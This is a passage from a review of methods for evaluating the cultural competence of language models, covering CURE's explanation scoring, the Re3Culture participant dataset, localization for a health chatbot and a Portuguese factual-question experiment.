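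AlKhamissi and colleagues propose more concrete remedies. They would keep the nation as "one layer among many", useful for regulation and some comparisons, and add local, transnational and diaspora ties. A test might compare what "freedom" or "authority" means in legal, religious, activist and everyday talk within one country. Social scientists would help lead every stage, from defining the problem to scoring. Community members would help write the scenarios and decide what counts as success, and the team would document how they reached those decisions. Annotators could tell stories or use continuous scales where a yes-or-no answer would hide too much.

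AlKhamissi and colleagues also want benchmarks to record disputes, with each annotator's reasons, and to return to the annotators later in case their views have changed. Such a benchmark can still be scored. Suppose six of ten reviewers accept a reply and four reject it for a shared reason. Under a majority key, the reply gets full marks. If the key keeps both positions, the reply passes with one group and fails with the other, and the developer has to decide openly whether that is acceptable. They did not test their remedies on a benchmark of their own, so they give no evidence of how much the results would change or what the work would cost.

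### Thick evaluation with a score

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, set out to measure the quality of a model's cultural reasoning. They used four collections of scenarios and asked ten models to respond to each case in two ways, once with only a label, such as "yes" for acceptable, and once with a short explanation as well. For each collection they scored a different quality of the explanation:

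| Scenarios | Cases and coverage | Quality scored | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd: stories about etiquette | 2,600 cases, 75 countries | Coverage: whether the explanation includes the essential parts of the recorded norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm: customs of smaller groups | 3,766 cases, 145 countries | Specificity: whether it states the smaller group's norm and not a broad one | 0.39–0.58 |
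| CASA: requests involving a cultural symbol | 1,198 cases, 17 countries | Connotation: whether it interprets the symbol correctly | 0.54–0.79 |
| CultureBank: people seeking advice | 22,990 cases, over 120 groups | Coherence: whether it connects the person, situation and norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Each model answered 1,000 cases from each collection in both formats, for a total of 80,000 responses. GPT-5 scored the explanations. Three trained annotators checked 400 responses, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81. They disagreed strongly on 78 of the 400, most often over distinctions between smaller groups.

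Vo and Koyejo conclude that tests of labels alone overestimate cultural competence. The low scores for coverage and specificity suggest that a model can pick the right label without stating the relevant custom, but the label scores are less clear. When every case counted equally, models usually did better without giving an explanation. When each type of answer counted equally, they scored 0.74 with an explanation and 0.67 without one. The choice of measure matters because 65% of the SpecNorm scenarios follow the norm. A model that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time but score only about 0.39 on the second measure.

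They also describe the four qualities as independent skills, since a model can do well on one and badly on another. But they measured each quality on a different collection, so the differences in scores may come from the material. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score of 0.30 for coherence could reflect poor reasoning in general or particular trouble with CultureBank's cases. Scoring all four qualities on the same responses would help separate these explanations.

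CURE still relies heavily on country labels. The prompts for three of its collections name a country, and those for the fourth name a cultural group. SpecNorm improves on this by describing a person's ethnicity in 67.5% of cases and religion in 26.1%. However, its statements come from the Wikipedia-based dataset that Fung and colleagues built, and a language model turned them into descriptions of people and situations. CultureBank's norms come from comments on social media. The models now have to explain the generalisations more fully, but doubts about their sources remain.

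The scoring also changes what "connotation" means. Participants in the South Asian workshops argued about what a beard or a sari suggested, whereas a model in CURE earns credit when its explanation fits a stored description of the symbol. The instructions for coverage require the explanation to preserve the recorded norm's scope, so a model that correctly said Pakistanis disagree about a custom might lose marks. The main judge is a language model, which Oh and colleagues warned against. The human audit provides some evidence that GPT-5 applies the rubric much as trained people do, but little evidence that people in the 145 countries would accept the answers, because three annotators cannot be insiders in all of them.

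### Letting people choose the situations

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, relied much more on people. Their dataset, Re3Culture, comes from more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose questions they considered plausible, important in their culture and likely to divide it from other cultures. They ranked the values that should guide an answer, then wrote the answer. They did this twice, once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected.

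The results support the constructivist view that values depend on the situation. Each participant had also filled in a standard questionnaire about general values. Yao and colleagues used it to predict which of two values the same person would put first in a concrete case, and were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conformity ranked above independence on questions of law and social justice, but well below it on personal life choices. The 53% may be somewhat too low, because a language model translated the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any errors would make the predictions look less accurate.

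Asking for reasons also revealed differences that a label alone would not show. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, the first out of concern for accuracy and the second for public safety and social order. A chatbot that told both of them "I agree" would match their answers, but if it then defended the position, it could easily give one of them a reason she did not share.

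Re3Culture still divides its participants into four communities named after countries, though nationality was only one criterion for joining, along with residence, language, family background and how people described themselves. On the general questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. Because the dataset keeps individual answers, researchers can look for divisions that the four labels don't show.

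The participants had only partial control over which situations were included. Language models filtered the candidate questions before anyone saw them, keeping those on which models playing different cultures gave different answers. Participants then had to reject any they did not think were distinctive. A dilemma about caring for a sick parent could therefore be excluded if people in all four places saw it the same way, even if it mattered greatly to them. The procedure suits research on cultural differences, but a team building a product for Koreans would also need situations that are not distinctive.

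### Localization and a health chatbot

Zhou and colleagues argue that much of cultural NLP doesn't need general cultural competence and would do better to pursue a more modest goal, localization for a named audience and use. Software companies offered their programs in many languages long before machine translation worked well, because they only had to translate the text in a particular menu or manual. Localization still involves choosing whom to serve. A website that offers "Spanish", for example, seldom lets users choose a regional variety. Zhou and colleagues want developers to make such choices openly.

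Zhou and colleagues want systems to be adaptive and discerning, which concerns competence, and inclusive and nuanced, which concerns coverage. Naming the audience and use makes these aims easier to balance, because a localized product can be limited to the groups it serves and the knowledge they need from it, while a general benchmark has to address all four aims everywhere.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that for a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may be a more useful cultural boundary than nationality. Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to explain how to take a new medicine. Its patients come from two countries, and some in each group have trouble with medical language. In a trial, 60% of these patients misunderstand the dose, compared with 10% of the others. If they make up 40% of the patients from the first country and 30% of those from the second, the clinic will find:

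| How the clinic sorts its patients | Patients who misunderstand the dose |
|---|---|
| First country / second country | 30% / 25% |
| Lower medical literacy / higher medical literacy | 60% / 10% |

Sorting by literacy reveals a gap of fifty points and suggests that the clinic should write more plainly. Sorting by nationality reveals a gap of five points and gives the clinic little idea what to do, though nationality would still help it guess which languages to offer and what patients call the medicine at home.

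The four aims then become practical decisions. To be adaptive, the chatbot offers a plainer explanation to patients who need one. To be discerning, it asks a patient whether she plans to fast, rather than guessing from her name, before it advises her about Ramadan. The clinic can make the chatbot inclusive by covering the languages its patients speak. It can make it nuanced by learning only the customs that affect treatment, such as what patients eat with their tablets. Zhou and colleagues think a health service may do better with cultural humility than with adaptations that could stereotype or stigmatise patients, whereas a recipe app can suggest local ingredients with little risk.

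The clinic can partly answer the objection about scores by asking patients to say in their own words how they would take the medicine and counting how many get it right. The count means the same for every group and doesn't depend on a theory of what Pakistanis or Poles believe. It doesn't show whether patients found the chatbot patronising, which the clinic would need to discuss with them.

In an experiment from Portugal, naming an audience more than doubled a model's accuracy. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, had nine Portuguese students write factual questions, such as who the first king was, phrased as in casual conversation and without mentioning Portugal. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 35.78% of the 327 questions that passed checking. When the researchers told it to assume the context of Portuguese culture, its accuracy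 rose to 77.68%.

Branco and colleagues treat that instruction as outside help that inflates a model's score, but a developer with a Portuguese audience can add it in one line. Their results also include Gervásio, a version of Llama with further training for Portuguese. Without the instruction, Gervásio scored 39.76% and the original Llama scored 25.69%, both in their 70-billion-parameter versions. With the instruction, the original scored slightly higher, 63.30% to 60.86%. So on this test, the extra training seems mainly to have taught the model which country to assume.

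The instruction is a country label, which suits questions about kings. The students' guidelines also required a single correct answer that anyone raised and educated in Portugal should know, which excludes anything the Portuguese disagree about. Localization permits such a test but requires a reason why the label fits the use.

### An assistant with no fixed audience

The obvious objection is that developers of a general-purpose assistant cannot specify its audience or use. The same program may draft a wedding invitation for a woman in Chennai and then explain a tax form to a student in Oslo. Zhou and colleagues' proposal does not fully cover this case, because their examples are applications with a particular purpose and they present localization as a more manageable goal than general competence.

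One reply is that each conversation has an audience and a use, even if the program has neither in advance. When the woman in Osaka wants to refuse her boss's invitation, the assistant can ask how formal their relationship is. A team could test this with pairs of requests that each omit a cultural detail, where the detail would change the right answer to only one of them. A good assistant would ask about the detail only for that request. The Portuguese results suggest such questions could be worthwhile, since Gemini often had the knowledge it needed once the audience was specified.

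Asking the woman what she wants has limits, though. She may have come to the assistant because she doesn't know how her boss will take a refusal. Yao and colleagues argue similarly for communities as a unit between universal rules and individual preferences, since suitable behaviour in social situations depends partly on what other people expect. Even an assistant that treats her as an individual needs some idea of how people in Japanese offices read a refusal.

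A developer could also treat a general assistant as a collection of common uses and localize the most frequent ones. Records of real conversations would help identify those uses, but the records describe the people who already use such systems. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations, 53.7% of the queries are in English. Oh and colleagues worry about a cycle in which people give up on a model that serves them badly, and developers then tune it further to those who stayed. A company that relied on its own records could miss the needs of Hausa speakers who tried the assistant once and gave up.

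Some defaults will remain. If a user asks what to bring to a dinner and says nothing else, the assistant must either ask a follow-up question or answer from somebody's customs. Under localization, the developer would state whose customs those are, but would have no rule for choosing them.

### Scale, comparison and repetition

Extending thick evaluation takes a lot of labor. The workshops covered three countries with 37 people for four hours each, or about 148 person-hours. At the same rate, the 75 countries in NormAd would need about 925 people and 3,700 person-hours, not counting recruitment, translation and analysis. Participants judge particular outputs, so evaluating a new model would mean repeating much of the work. A team that already has CURE's datasets can score thousands of new responses with little more than computing time.

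Comparing communities also becomes harder, because if each one chooses its own criteria, a score of 80 in Lahore and 70 in Colombo does not mean that the system works better in Lahore. A government choosing one model for many regions would want that comparison, which a survey-based audit provides, at least in principle. One partial solution is to have the same panel compare two systems without knowing which is which. The panel can then report which system serves its members better, but not where either system works best.

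Repetition is a problem for both approaches. Discussion changes the people who take part. One Sri Lankan participant predicted that everyone would have "a more keen eye" next time, so a second session with the same group would not repeat the first. Researchers could show the same outputs to a separate panel and see whether it raises the same complaints. A survey-style test is easy to repeat exactly, but work by Khan and colleagues suggests that its result may change if the options are reordered.

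A team can limit the expense by using workshops to find out what matters and automatic tests for whatever has a clear answer. The clinic could check every new version of its chatbot for the correct dose and bring patients back when the advice on fasting changes. The risk lies in turning a panel's argument into a rubric. CURE's treatment of connotation shows how easily a rubric can omit the argument, so the panel should see the rubric before anyone uses it to score a model.
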